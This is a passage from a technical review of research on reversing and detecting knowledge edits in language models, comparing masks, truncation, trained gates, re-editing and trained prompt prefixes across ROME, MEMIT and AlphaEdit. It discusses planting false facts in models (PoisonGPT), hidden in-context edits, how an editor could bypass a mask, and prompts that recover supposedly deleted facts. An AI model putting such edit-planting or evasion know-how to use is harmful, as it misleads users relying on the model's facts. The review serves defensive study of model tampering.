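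The masks were also partly specific to their training facts. For ROME edits in GPT-2 XL, preference for the original object was 83 percent on the training edits and almost the same on new ones, but in Qwen2.5 it fell from 87 percent on the training edits to 68 percent on new ones. On ten relations absent from training, the ROME masks scored 77 percent in GPT-2 XL and 59 percent in Llama 3.2.

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, here Wikipedia articles. ROME edits raised it sharply in GPT-2 XL, and the mask undid about 70 percent of the rise. A few edits left the model nearly useless, including one that raised perplexity to 21.8 million, which the mask brought down to 55. The published average of 44.5 cannot include that case, which would have pushed it far higher. Where the edits did little harm, as in Llama 3.2 and with MEMIT in GPT-2 XL, the masked model predicted text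 slightly worse than the edited one.

### Other editing methods and unedited models

*The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, by a different group, repeated the experiment with 1,000 training facts and 1,000 test facts. It trained masks for MEMIT, AlphaEdit, RECT, PRUNE and CoME, a relative of MEMIT that also tries to unlearn the old fact. The top-1 match was 77 to 83 percent in GPT-2 XL, 71 to 78 percent in GPT-J and 62 to 78 percent in Llama 3 8B. Masks trained on one method and tested on others reached 56 to 79 percent. This is good evidence that the original result holds up. The transfer between methods is less surprising given that all five, in this experiment, compute their keys and values in the same way and change the same layers.

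The group also applied the masks to unedited models and had another language model judge their answers to factual prompts. GPT-2 XL's share of correct answers fell from 22 percent to between 4 and 14 percent, depending on the mask. GPT-J's fell from 33 percent to between 27 and 29 percent, while Llama 3's changed little, from 53 percent to between 49 and 54 percent. In GPT-2 XL, the mask removes weights that the model needs for ordinary recall, so an inspector who applied it as a precaution could damage an unedited model.

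### The over-attention account

To explain why one mask works on so many edits, Holmov and colleagues examined how the edited object comes to dominate the output. Every attention block and MLP adds its output to a running total for each token, called the residual stream, and the model computes its prediction from the final total. The logit lens applies the model's last step to an intermediate vector, which gives a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Holmov and colleagues used it to measure how much each block added to the score of the edited or the original object, averaged over 1,000 facts.

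In GPT-2 XL, the MLP in the edited layer added 4.55 to the edited object's score, 35 times the baseline of 0.13. Later attention blocks also added far more than usual. In Llama 3.2, the edited layer's contribution grew modestly, but attention contributions jumped in layers 19 to 21. The MLPs after the edited layer contributed roughly as much for edited facts as for original ones, except for a late rise in Llama after the attention spike. MEMIT produced the same pattern, with a smaller increase at each edited layer. The masks greatly reduced the attention spikes and kept the later MLPs' contributions close to their original levels.

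On this account, the edited layer writes an oversized signal into the residual stream, which also explains why edited answers have unusually high probability. Later attention blocks focus on that signal, so the original fact, though still in the model, no longer reaches the output. Holmov and colleagues call this overattention.

However, the logit lens measures what an attention block outputs, not where it attends. An attention block copies information from earlier tokens, weighted by how strongly it attends to each. If the vector at the subject's name contains much more of the edited object, the block's output will too, even if its attention has not shifted.

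Wang and colleagues measured attention directly in GPT-J after editing it with ROME. They used prompts that mention the edited subject but whose correct answer is not the edited object. For example, after an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to New York, the model may also give "New York" as the tower's colour. The edited object's probability correlated with the extra attention the model paid to the subject's last token (0.53 to 0.55). Restoring the base model's attention weights in ten consecutive layers cut that probability by 54 percent in one test and 90 percent in another. This is causal evidence that over-attention contributes to an edit's side effects, but not that it produces the edited answer when the prompt asks for the edited fact.

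Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, did study the edited answer, comparing GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B before and after about 50 successful edits per method, all to facts the base model had known. Attention blocks in the middle and late layers supplied most of the new answer's gain, as Holmov and colleagues would predict. But attention blocks and MLPs together suppressed the original answer, which is hard to reconcile with MLPs still processing the original fact as before. They also changed the answer by steering the outputs of selected blocks, leaving the weights unchanged. In layers 15 to 40 of GPT-2 XL, steering the attention outputs produced the new answer for 98 percent of facts, while steering the MLP outputs did so for 3 percent.

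*Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation* (Gupta, Prateepamornkul et al., 2025) also gives some support for the oversized signal. It measured the length of the vector that each block adds to the residual stream in Llama 3 8B. The MLP in layer 8 accounted for 1 percent of the total before editing, 7 percent after 10,000 AlphaEdit edits and almost 40 percent after 10,000 MEMIT edits. The paper calls this importance hacking, because the edited layers come to dominate the others. A single edit changes a layer's average output far less, so we can infer little about one planted fact from these figures.

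### Whether edits depend on over-attention

Holmov and colleagues make the stronger claim that edits cannot succeed without the masked weights. To test it, they kept the mask active while making new edits with ROME. The success rate fell from 98 to 38 percent, and it fell for every type of relation.

ROME's formula suggests a simpler explanation. ROME computes ΔW so that the whole edited matrix maps k∗ to v∗, without accounting for a mask. With the mask active, the matrix returns (W′ ⊙ M)k∗, which differs from v∗ because the mask removes part of the update. The test therefore resembles the reversal experiment, except that the mask is applied earlier.

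An editor who knew about the mask could work around it. Each entry of v∗ depends on one row of the matrix, and in GPT-2 XL even the most heavily masked row keeps a quarter of its weights. An update confined to the surviving weights could therefore still produce v∗ exactly, and ROME constructs v∗ to make the model give the edited answer. The drop to 38 percent shows only that standard ROME fails against the mask. For the same reason, the mask would not protect a downloadable model against tampering, although Holmov and colleagues suggest it might.

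Wang and colleagues added a penalty to the search for v∗ that restrains any attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention block) that attends too strongly to the subject. In GPT-J, ROME with this penalty still made the edited object more probable than the original for 99.8 percent of prompts and for 96.4 percent of rephrased prompts, the latter down from 99.6 percent without the penalty. If edits depended on excess attention, the penalty should have weakened them more than this. However, it did not remove all of the excess attention. On questions about other attributes of the edited subject, the model preferred the right answer 28 percent of the time, up from 12 percent without the penalty but far below the unedited model's 80 percent.

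Gupta and colleagues stopped the search for v∗ as soon as the new object became the most probable answer. With a version of ROME that edits facts in batches, this early stopping lowered the edited object's average probability in GPT-2 XL from 0.98 to 0.47. After 10,000 edits, 95 percent still held, compared with 79 percent without early stopping. Edits therefore seem to work without making the new object so highly probable. A mask trained on ordinary ROME edits might not undo these milder ones.

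### Edited models that revert to the original answer

If an edit only suppresses a fact, the right context might bring the fact back. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call an edit superficial when the model gives the new answer to the plain prompt but the old answer when certain text precedes the prompt. They use three kinds of prefix: a short Wikipedia summary of the original answer, the original answer repeated several times, or a question that contains it, such as "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?"

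The table shows how often, in percent, edited versions of Llama 3 8B reverted to the original answer on CounterFact facts. Without a prefix, the new answer was more probable than the old one in every case.

| Method | Wikipedia summary | Repeated answer | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 55 | 62 | 38 |
| MEMIT | 53 | 40 | 37 |
| AlphaEdit | 73 | 68 | 35 |

Xie and colleagues built the test set from facts that the base model knew and that had already reverted after an edit with ROME, MEMIT or MEND, so these rates do not measure how often edits revert in general. The prefixes also state or describe the original answer, so the model could be copying it from the prompt. A control with a third answer in the prefix would show how much of the effect is copying.

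They then traced where the old answer came from. At the subject's last token, the prefix slowed the build-up of the new answer in the early layers, but the new answer still ranked above the old one there. The old answer rose in later layers, where certain attention heads added it at the end of the prompt. Switching off the most active of these heads in ROME-edited Llama 3 lowered the old answer's probability from 57 to 36 percent and raised the new answer's from 16 to 21 percent, so the heads cause only part of the reversion.

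Both studies find that late attention layers largely decide which answer the model gives, but Holmov and colleagues find that these layers carry the edited object, while Xie and colleagues find that they carry the original one. The prompts may explain this difference, since attention moves information from the context and only the prompts of Xie and colleagues contain the original answer. The disagreement about MLPs is harder to resolve. Xie and colleagues found that the original answer was consistently less probable in an MLP's output than in its input, so the MLPs do not seem to bring it back, at least at the end of the prompt.

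### Suppressed or erased

It is still unclear where the original answer comes from when it returns. The edited matrix alone is not enough to recover the old value, as the three-by-three example showed, but the other layers keep whatever they contribute to the fact. Holmov and colleagues write that the original facts "remain encoded", and their comparisons suggest that the answer comes mostly from outside the edited matrix.

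Holmov and colleagues also tried several cruder ways of deleting weights. When they removed whole rows or columns, they had to delete 90 to 100 percent of the matrix before the model preferred the original object for 90 percent of facts. So little of the matrix was left that it could not have been supplying the answer. They also cite earlier evidence that when one layer stops working, later layers partly make up for it.

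They also selected individual weights by their size in the edited matrix. Setting about 40 percent of them to zero in GPT-2 XL, or 50 percent in Llama 3.2, restored the preference for 90 percent of facts. Putting the original values back in the same positions worked far less well. Both methods remove the edit from those positions, but zeroing also removes the original values. If the answer came from those values, putting them back should have worked at least as well as zeroing. Zeroing probably helps by weakening the whole matrix, so that other routes through the model determine the answer.

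The trained mask is more selective, but it too leaves most of the update in place, whereas truncation removes nearly all of it. In GPT-2 XL, the average size of ΔW was 18.5 over the whole matrix and 1.85 over the masked positions, so at least nine tenths of the update remains.

Suppression is therefore a fair description of the model as a whole, but not of the edited matrix's response to the edited key. *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* similarly cautions that recovering an answer does not prove the knowledge is intact in any particular internal representation.

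Other evidence suggests that the old answer remains recoverable after an edit. *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?* (2023) reports attacks that recovered 38 percent of the facts that editing methods such as ROME had supposedly deleted from models like GPT-J, partly by reading traces in the hidden states of intermediate layers. In *The Tokens Remember* (2026), splitting the prompt into unusual tokens brought back the answer "George Orwell" after AlphaEdit had replaced it.

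Holmov and colleagues argue that suppression also explains why edits fail to spread to related facts. For example, editing a model to make Lyon the capital of France does not change everything else that depends on which city is the capital. But if the model stores related facts separately, overwriting one would also leave the others unchanged, so this failure is consistent with both suppression and overwriting.

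### What the mask adds for an inspector

Training a mask requires the base model's outputs, a list of original answers and thousands of practice edits to the unedited weights. An inspector who has those weights can subtract them from the suspect model's weights and reverse the edit exactly. If the suspect model was also fine-tuned, the inspector can replace the edited matrix with the base model's version and lose only what fine-tuning changed in that matrix. Either option is better than a mask, which fails on a fifth to a third of edits and took about 40 hours to train on a GPU for ROME.

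When the base model is unavailable, the natural alternative to the mask is truncation, which needs no training. The table compares the two methods' reversal accuracy in percent. The MEMIT and AlphaEdit rows cover about 1,000 edits made together. The experiments used different facts and settings, so small differences in accuracy mean little.

| Method | Model | Mask | Truncation |
|---|---|---|---|
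| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 77 | 94 |
| ROME | Qwen2.5-7B | 66 | 63 |
| MEMIT | GPT-J | 72 | 59 |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5-7B | 60 | 47 |
| AlphaEdit | GPT-2 XL | 78 | 81 |
| AlphaEdit | Llama 3 8B | 78 | 63 |

Truncation is clearly better for ROME edits in GPT-2 XL, where the largest component is almost entirely the edit. The mask works better for MEMIT and AlphaEdit edits in the larger models, where the edit does not stand out among the components.

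That advantage would be most useful to an inspector who has only the edited weights, and such an inspector may be able to get it. They could treat the suspect model as the base, make practice edits on top of it, and train a mask to restore the suspect model's own answers. The planted fact would be in every practice matrix, but the loss would not penalize removing it as long as no training prompt concerned that fact. If the mask worked on the planted edit as it does on other new edits, it would remove the planted edit too. Holmov and colleagues did not try this, and the inspector would still have to know which layer to mask.

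## Undoing chosen edits and keeping the others

Removing the largest singular components of an edited matrix undoes useful corrections along with a planted falsehood. Jiang and colleagues studied how to reverse only chosen edits when the inspector has the edited model and a list of the harmful facts, each given as a subject and a relation. The treated model should return to the base model's answers on those facts while keeping the edited answers on all the other edited facts, which the inspector cannot list.

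### How the gates work

Instead of deleting whole components, Jiang and colleagues adjust single entries inside them, on the hypothesis that each edit depends on only a small share of the entries. The procedure for one edited matrix is:

1. Use singular value decomposition to separate the r largest components from the rest. As in their test of whole-component removal, r is 256 or 512, depending on the model. The rest stays fixed.
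2. Give every entry of the large components' input and output directions a gate, a number between 0 and 1, and multiply the entry by it.
3. Rescale each direction to its original length.
4. Rebuild the large components from the new directions and the old singular values, and add the rest back.
5. Run the model on the chosen facts, adjust the gates to lower a training loss, and repeat.

All gates start at 0.9. Equal gates cancel out in the rescaling, so training begins with exactly the edited matrix. In GPT-2 XL, one matrix has about two million gates.

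A small example shows the difference from whole-component removal. Suppose a matrix contains two edits. For the key (0, 1, 0) it returns (0, 6, 0), a useful correction, and for (0, 0, 1) it returns (0, 8, 0), a falsehood. The largest component is the middle row, with singular value 10 and input direction (0, 0.6, 0.8). Closing the gate on the 0.8 leaves (0, 0.6, 0), which rescaling turns into (0, 1, 0):

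```
 edited matrix     whole removal        gates

3   0   0          3   0   0          3   0   0
0   6   8          0   0   0          0   10  0
0   0   0          0   0   0          0   0   0
```

The gates remove the falsehood and keep the correction, but rescaling strengthens the correction from 6 to 10, so the result in this example would be better without rescaling. But in a real matrix, closing gates also weakens whatever else the component stores, and rescaling compensates for that. When Jiang and colleagues left out rescaling, 61 percent of the CounterFact edits they wanted to keep survived in GPT-2 XL, down from 74 percent.

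The example is easy because the two keys use different entries. Real keys have thousands of entries, and the keys for two subjects overlap heavily, so training has to find a combination of partly closed gates that affects one subject much more than the other.

### The training loss

The loss has two terms:

L = λ_ref · L_ref + λ_int · L_int.

L_ref is the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities of a reference model and those of the gated model, averaged over the chosen facts. The reference model is the edited model after whole-component removal, and it is used in place of the missing base model.

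L_int is the average of ‖(W_top − W_gated)k‖² over all tokens in the prompts except the last token of the subject's name. W_top is the sum of the large components before gating, W_gated is the same sum after gating, and k is the matrix's input vector at that token. Locate-then-edit methods insert a fact at the subject's last token, so this term penalises changes to the matrix's output at the other tokens.

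Neither term includes the remaining edits, but L_int protects them indirectly. Without L_int, only 23 percent of the remaining CounterFact answers in GPT-2 XL stayed the same, close to the 21 percent after whole-component removal, and on zsRE the figure fell from 77 to 6 percent.

The right balance between the terms depends on the data. To reverse 50 facts, Jiang and colleagues set λ_int to 100 on CounterFact and 10,000 on zsRE, and λ_ref to 10 on both. An inspector with a different set of facts would have to choose a value without knowing which other edits to check it against.

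MEMIT and AlphaEdit change several layers. The inspector starts at the highest edited layer, writes the new matrix into the model and moves down, so that each layer's gates train with the higher layers already reversed. But treating a lower layer changes the vectors that reach the higher layers, whose gates are already fixed.

### Gates, whole removal and re-editing

Jiang and colleagues reused the 100-edit models from their test of whole-component removal. They reversed either 50 edits together or one at a time.

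They also tried the simpler alternative of editing the chosen facts again. They used AlphaEdit on the layers that the original method changed, with the reference model's next-token probabilities as the target. Like the gates, this does not require the base model.

The table shows results for reversing 50 of the 100 edits. The number before the slash is the percentage of remaining edits for which the next token still matched the edited model's, and the number after it is the percentage of chosen edits for which it matched the base model's. Each result comes from two runs of 50 facts, so differences of a few points mean little.

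| Method | Model | CounterFact: whole removal | CounterFact: re-editing | CounterFact: gates | zsRE: whole removal | zsRE: re-editing | zsRE: gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 21 / 95 | 85 / 85 | 74 / 96 | 4 / 99 | 47 / 99 | 77 / 97 |
| ROME | GPT-J | 31 / 81 | 95 / 76 | 89 / 81 | 0 / 100 | 89 / 100 | 98 / 98 |
| ROME | Llama 2 7B | 24 / 89 | 83 / 87 | 75 / 86 | 5 / 100 | 48 / 100 | 76 / 99 |
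| ROME | Mistral-7B | 31 / 84 | 94 / 81 | 90 / 84 | 37 / 97 | 77 / 97 | 93 / 95 |
| ROME | Llama 3 8B | 31 / 79 | 91 / 76 | 84 / 76 | 4 / 79 | 86 / 61 | 87 / 73 |
| MEMIT | GPT-J | 18 / 40 | 94 / 41 | 58 / 40 | 18 / 100 | 79 / 100 | 69 / 98 |
| MEMIT | Mistral-7B | 25 / 63 | 84 / 65 | 70 / 62 | 23 / 98 | 56 / 98 | 85 / 97 |
| MEMIT | Llama 3 8B | 24 / 61 | 77 / 59 | 55 / 59 | 4 / 57 | 47 / 38 | 49 / 47 |

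Whole removal probably destroys nearly all the remaining edits. Where the table shows 20 or 30 percent, this is probably because the edited and base models agree on some of these reworded prompts anyway.

For every model and editing method tested on CounterFact, re-editing preserved the remaining edits better than the gates did. On zsRE, the gates usually did better, with MEMIT and AlphaEdit edits to GPT-J as clear exceptions. Jiang and colleagues suggest that re-editing many facts damages earlier edits, particularly when subjects recur. The stock phrases that begin models' answers to zsRE questions may also contribute. If the reference model starts most answers the same way, re-editing inserts that opening 50 times, and the opening could spread to answers to other questions.

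Re-editing with AlphaEdit usually worked better than re-editing with the original method. For MEMIT edits from CounterFact in Llama 3, AlphaEdit restored 59 percent of the chosen answers, while MEMIT restored 10 percent. An inspector therefore does not need to identify the original method, but does need to know which layers it changed.

### Reversing a single edit

Re-editing has a clear advantage when only one of the 100 edits is harmful. In GPT-J and Llama 2, across all four editing methods and both datasets, it left 96 to nearly 100 percent of the other edited answers unchanged. The gates left 56 to 97 percent unchanged.

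The gates did worst on AlphaEdit edits from CounterFact in GPT-J, where reversing one edit changed 44 percent of the other edited answers. Jiang and colleagues attribute the problems with multi-layer edits in GPT-J to entanglement between layers. Yet re-editing changed less than 1 percent of the answers in the same models, so it is possible to change one fact there with almost no effect on the others. The weight on L_int may contribute to the problem, since it was 100 times lower for single CounterFact edits than for groups of 50.

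The closest match to PoisonGPT is a ROME edit from CounterFact in GPT-J. Re-editing restored the base model's next token for 77 percent of such edits and preserved 99 percent of the other edits. The gates restored 81 percent and preserved 93 percent. Re-editing is the better choice if the other edits are worth keeping.

### Whether the chosen edits are really gone

The reversal scores in the table are for the same rewordings that Jiang and colleagues used to train the gates. They also tested the models on the original editing prompts, to check whether the edits were gone or the gates had only fitted the rewordings.

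Reversal was much less complete on reworded prompts. For ROME edits from CounterFact, the share of chosen facts for which the model gave the base model's next token fell from 96 percent on the original prompts to 59 percent on reworded ones in GPT-2 XL, from 84 to 49 percent in Mistral and from 76 to 46 percent in Llama 3. On zsRE, the scores on the original prompts were 71, 80 and 56 percent in the same three models. Before reversal, all these scores were between 0 and 20 percent, so the gates carry over to new wordings, but only partly. The scores do not show how many failures were the planted answer and how many were new mistakes.

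To make the gates less dependent on wording, Jiang and colleagues add a small random vector to the key at the subject's last token during training. In Mistral, this reduced the remaining KL divergence from the base model from 2.86 to 1.42 on the original CounterFact prompts.

Another of their experiments shows that testing on the training prompts can be very misleading. With gates on the input directions only, Llama 3 gave the base model's next token for 74 percent of the chosen facts on the rewordings, almost as many as with the full set of gates, but for only 12 percent on the original prompts. An inspector should therefore test a reversal on wordings not used in training. Training on several wordings of each fact would probably help too.

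### Whether separate edits use separate entries

Jiang and colleagues conclude that edits are sparse within the large components and not strongly entangled when their number is moderate. They base this hypothesis partly on experiments in *AdaEdit* (Li and Chu, 2025), which kept only 20 percent of the entries in MEMIT updates to Llama 2 and set the others to zero. This did not reduce editing performance over 500 edits. Li and Chu's own editing method keeps only the largest entries of each update's singular vectors and rescales them. Jiang and colleagues adopted the rescaling step.

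However, Li and Chu got this result whether they kept the largest entries or a random selection. If a random fifth of the entries is enough, the edit is probably spread redundantly across the matrix. Their finding does not show that two edits depend on different entries, and it concerns the update matrix, which an inspector without the base model does not have.

The survival of the remaining edits is also weak evidence. Re-editing often preserves them better without assuming anything about sparse entries, and the gates preserve them only when L_int restricts the changes. With two million adjustable numbers, training may find a change that mainly affects the chosen subjects even if every edit uses every entry. A more direct test would be to reverse each edit separately and measure how much the sets of closed gates overlap.

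### From 100 edits to 1,000

Reversing 50 edits is harder when the model contains 1,000 of them. The table gives CounterFact results, again on rewordings and in the same format as before. Jiang and colleagues left out ROME because it performs poorly after so many successive edits.

| Method | Model | Gates, 100 edits | Gates, 1,000 edits | Re-editing, 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimIE | GPT-2 XL | 73 / 98 | 36 / 92 | 75 / 78 |
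| SimIE | Llama 3 8B | 80 / 74 | 63 / 81 | 81 / 80 |
| MEMIT | GPT-2 XL | 84 / 82 | 61 / 79 | 74 / 73 |
| MEMIT | Llama 3 8B | 55 / 59 | 28 / 30 | 100 / 0 |
| AlphaEdit | GPT-2 XL | 84 / 84 | 76 / 80 | 89 / 79 |
| AlphaEdit | Llama 3 8B | 57 / 50 | 44 / 55 | 56 / 62 |

In every row, fewer of the remaining edits survived with the gates. The largest drop was for SimIE in GPT-2 XL, where 1,000 edits to one matrix have to share 256 gated components. On zsRE, survival for the same model and method fell less, from 77 to 73 percent.

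The trade-off is sharper on the original CounterFact prompts. After 1,000 SimIE edits to GPT-2 XL, whole removal restored 92 percent of the chosen answers but preserved only 1 percent of the remaining edits. The gates restored 62 percent and preserved 51 percent, and re-editing restored 37 percent and preserved 98 percent.

Neither selective method worked well on Llama 3 after 1,000 MEMIT edits. Re-editing preserved everything else only because it hardly changed the model. Such models may be difficult to repair because successive edits distort their weights. Li and Chu found that the norm of the edited weights in Llama 2 rose from 117 to 122 over the first 100 successive MEMIT edits, then to 9,291 after 1,000. There may be little reason to preserve the remaining edits in a model so badly distorted.

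### Errors in the reference model and the list of facts

Both the gates and re-editing copy the reference model, including its mistakes. Youssef and colleagues give two examples from Llama 3 after whole-component removal. When prompted for where the band Immaculate Machine started, the treated model still output "Sheffield", the planted answer. For the musician Doug Paisley, the edit had changed his citizenship from Canada to Belgium, and after removal the model output "the United States". Training towards these references would preserve "Sheffield" and replace Belgium with another wrong country.

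A poor reference probably also explains why neither selective method restored many of GPT-J's original answers after MEMIT edits from CounterFact. If the base model is available, the inspector can avoid this problem by using its answers as the target.

Errors in the list of harmful facts can cause selective reversal to undo the wrong edits or miss harmful ones. Jiang and colleagues assume that an earlier detection step has identified the edits correctly, and they did not test what happens when it has not. If a classifier wrongly flags a legitimate correction, selective reversal will try to undo it. Any harmful edit missing from the list will probably survive, whereas removing all the edits might have undone it.

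Sometimes the legitimate edits are easier to list than the harmful ones, for example when a publisher documents its corrections. The inspector could then remove the large components, losing all the edits, and reinsert the documented corrections. This would not require finding the harmful facts first, but nobody appears to have tested it.

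## Recovering the original answer through the prompt alone

MEMENTO leaves the edited model's weights as they are and puts a short trained prefix in front of the question, whereas truncation, masks and gates all change the edited matrix. Baser and colleagues at the National University of Singapore presented the method in November 2026 in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*. With the prefix, edited models gave the base model's next token for 80 percent of edited facts that were not in the training set. But the prefix also helped unedited models answer correctly, which makes the 80 percent harder to interpret.

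### Edits placed in the prompt

The approach grew out of research on edits that don't change the weights. In-context knowledge editing puts a false statement and some worked examples ahead of the user's question, and the model then gives the false answer. A company that sells access to a model could add such text without its users seeing it. In *How to Make LLMs Forget*, Youssef and colleagues tried to detect and undo these edits in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 3.1 8B.

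The detector, a logistic regression on the ten highest next-token probabilities, reached F1 scores of 83 to 86 percent on a balanced test. However, the edited prompts averaged 877 tokens and the unedited ones about eight, so the detector may partly have learned to recognise the effect of a long run of examples. A control with harmless examples would have shown whether it had.

To undo the edits, Youssef and colleagues inserted vectors called "reversal tokens" between the hidden text and the question. They trained these tokens to make the model's predictions match those for the question alone. Without the tokens, the top prediction matched in at most 2 percent of cases. With ten tokens, it matched in 72 percent of cases in GPT-2 XL, 83 percent in GPT-J and 84 percent in Llama 3.1, averaged over five runs. The tokens also changed 9 to 16 percent of the answers to prompts that contained no edit.

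Ordinary tokens were less reliable. The best runs reached 79 percent in GPT-2 XL and 73 percent in GPT-J, but no run exceeded 1 percent in Llama 3.1. In the two older models, the best single token was the marker for the start of a new text, which probably leads the model to treat everything before it as unrelated.

In these experiments, the original knowledge was certainly intact, and the model only had to ignore some text. A weight edit adds no text to ignore, so a prefix has to change how the model processes the subject.

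### How MEMENTO trains the prefix

MEMENTO places 16 extra vectors, which need not correspond to any word, before the vectors for the question's tokens. Training adjusts only the extra vectors, using edits whose original and edited objects are known. In GPT-2 XL, the extra vectors contain 25,600 numbers, while the shared mask of Holmov and colleagues has about ten million entries.

The loss is L = L_rec + L_pref + 0.1·L_flu + L_dist. Let ℓ(y) be the average log-probability per token that the edited model assigns to the answer y, given the prefix and the question.

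- **Recovery:** L_rec = −ℓ(o) makes the original object more probable.
- **Preference:** L_pref = −log σ(2ℓ(o) − 2ℓ(o∗) − 0.5), where σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The term is about 0.97 when both objects are equally probable and 0.02 when a one-token original is ten times as probable as a one-token replacement.
- **Fluency:** L_flu is the KL divergence between the edited model's predictions with and without the prefix on ten general sentences.
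- **Distillation:** L_dist compares the base model's next-token probabilities with those of the edited model plus prefix. It is the only term that uses the base model.

The text version uses 16 ordinary tokens and only the first two terms. Because a token cannot change gradually, the program searches by substitution. At each step, it uses gradients to propose replacements, tests 256 candidate sequences on eight facts and moves to the best one. It accepts only sequences that the tokeniser would reproduce from the written text, so a user can type the result into a prompt box.

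### Results on edited models

Baser and colleagues tested the prefix alongside their own versions of the shared mask. They used 1,000 CounterFact facts for training, 1,000 others for testing, and five editing methods, none of them ROME. The table gives reversal accuracy in percent, averaged over the five methods. "Transfer" means they trained the prefix or mask on one method's edits and tested it on edits made with the others.

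| Model | Mask | Mask, transfer | Vectors | Vectors, transfer | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 79 | 75 | 78 | 76 | 52 |
| GPT-J | 73 | 72 | 79 | 78 | 48 |
| Llama 3 8B | 67 | 62 | 83 | 81 | 46 |

Overall, the vectors average 80.07 percent, compared with 49.0 percent for text. The vectors beat the mask by seven percentage points (9.58 percent in relative terms), and all of that lead comes from the two larger models. Transfer lowered the vectors' scores by less than two points on average.

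The choice of 16 vectors may have slightly inflated the results. In a comparison of seven prompt lengths on MEMIT edits, the scores for 16 vectors are identical to the final MEMIT scores, which suggests that the same facts were used both to choose the length and to test it. But eight vectors did nearly as well, so the effect is probably small.

The missing baseline is a bigger problem for the text version. Depending on the model and method, between 3 and 15 percent of the test edits had failed, and some of those prompts may have matched the base model without any prefix. The experiment also did not test a random 16-token prefix. Without these comparisons, it is hard to know how much of the 49 percent came from the search.

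A prefix could weaken an edit by making the vector that enters the edited matrix overlap less with the edited key. Baser and colleagues measured the length of ΔWk at the subject's last token in models edited with MEMIT. The prefix reduced it by 82 percent in GPT-2 XL, 87 percent in GPT-J and 64 percent in Llama 3. But the reduction was similar for facts the prefix failed to recover, so weakening the edit is not enough to restore the original answer. A prefix should be able to weaken a ROME edit in the same way, but this is untested.

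### Better recall in unedited models

Baser and colleagues then added the trained vectors to unedited models, as they had done with the masks. They scored the answers with the language-model judge and with a stricter rule that required the continuation to begin with the right answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the prefixes trained on the five editing methods.

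| Model | Judge, no prefix | Judge, prefix | Strict, no prefix | Strict, prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 22 | 35 | 15 | 32 |
| GPT-J | 33 | 58 | 20 | 55 |
| Llama 3 8B | 53 | 73 | 29 | 65 |

Average recall rose from 35.8 to 55.1 percent by the judge's count and from 21.1 to 50.9 percent by the strict count.

Adding the prefix raised the strict count from 59 to 92 percent of the judge's count, which shows that the prefix partly teaches the models a format. Without it, they often approached the answer indirectly or drifted off topic, while with it they usually answered at once. Some of the gain in the judge's count may have the same cause, because a model that spends 32 tokens off topic may never state a fact it could have given.

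The researchers interpret their results to mean that models store facts they do not readily retrieve. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) provide independent evidence for this. They counted a fact as stored if a model could reproduce it when given the Wikipedia passage leading up to it. By this standard, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 models stored 95 to 98 percent of 2,150 facts, but without step-by-step reasoning they failed to recall 25 to 33 percent when asked in several ways.

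### A trace of the fact or a good guess

Better recall in unedited models does not rule out a remaining trace of the original fact in an edited model, because a general aid to recall can bring back an edited fact only if some trace of it remains. But a model could also guess the original answer without any trace of it. The prefix could teach the model which answers are common for each kind of question, and CounterFact has many questions of the same kind.

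Earlier work gives good reason to consider that a prompt may be guessing the original answer. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, found that prompts trained on one set of facts exploit regularities in the data to predict others. The survey *Give Me the Facts!* (2023) reports that some optimised prompts even retrieve "facts" from models with random weights, which cannot have stored any.

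A prefix can also carry information about the test. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, trained a copy of a small Llama model on the answers to a multiple-choice biology test and optimised a prefix on that copy. The prefix raised the original model's score from 39.9 to 53.8 percent. They calculated that a 100-token prefix can hold about 1,500 bits, roughly enough to encode the correct answers that an earlier attack had obtained. MEMENTO's 16-token text holds only about 250 bits and its training did not include the test answers, so it cannot have memorised them, though it could still have learned general patterns.

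The recall results are also hard to reconcile with GPT-J's published score of 80 percent. The prefix trained on MEMIT edits raised the unedited model's strict score from 19.5 to 57.5 percent, so it must have changed the opening words for at least 38 percent of prompts. With the prefix, the edited and unedited models also had nearly identical hidden states at the end of the prompt (cosine similarity 0.99). The edited model with the prefix should therefore match the unedited model's answers without the prefix on at most about 62 percent of prompts. The same calculation for Llama 3 gives a limit of 57 percent, but its published score is 84 percent.

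The two tests may have used different prompts, or the base model may also have received the prefix when it supplied the answers for comparison. In the second case, the 80 percent would mean that the edit hardly matters once both models have the prefix, not that the edited model behaves as it did before the edit.

Three controls would help to settle the matter:

- **Wrong answers.** Score separately the prompts that the base model gets wrong. A prefix that reverses edits should restore the wrong answers, while one that improves recall should replace them with correct ones. This requires no new training.
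- **A prefix trained without edits.** Train the vectors to draw correct answers from an unedited model, then use them on an edited one. If they recover as many original answers, the prefix has learned nothing specific to editing.
- **Invented facts.** Teach one copy of a model some made-up facts that nobody could guess, leave a second copy untaught, and make the same edits to both. If the prefix recovers the invented answers only in the copy that learned them, they must come from traces in the weights.

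### Alternative tokenisations

The same group's earlier method, Toketive, avoids most of this ambiguity because it involves no training. A tokeniser normally splits text in one fixed way, but its vocabulary allows many others. "Needle" could be split into "Need" and "le", or into single letters. A different split keeps the text the same but changes the vectors inside the model, so the key at the end of the subject's name may no longer match the edited one.

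In *The Tokens Remember*, Baser and colleagues gave five models 30 random tokenisations of each question, using only questions that the models had answered correctly before editing. After edits by MEMIT, AlphaEdit and four other methods, again not including ROME, 38.6 percent of the tokenisations brought back the original answer. Unusual tokenisations also confuse unedited models. In one test on Llama 3, 70 percent of the tokenisations gave the right answer before a MEMIT edit and 44 percent did afterwards, so the edit removed little more than a third of the correct responses.

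Toketive turns this into a test for edits in four steps:

1. Ask the question with normal tokenisation. Record the answer and the hidden state at the subject's last token, a third of the way through the model.
2. Generate other tokenisations and keep those whose hidden state is moderately similar to the recorded one.
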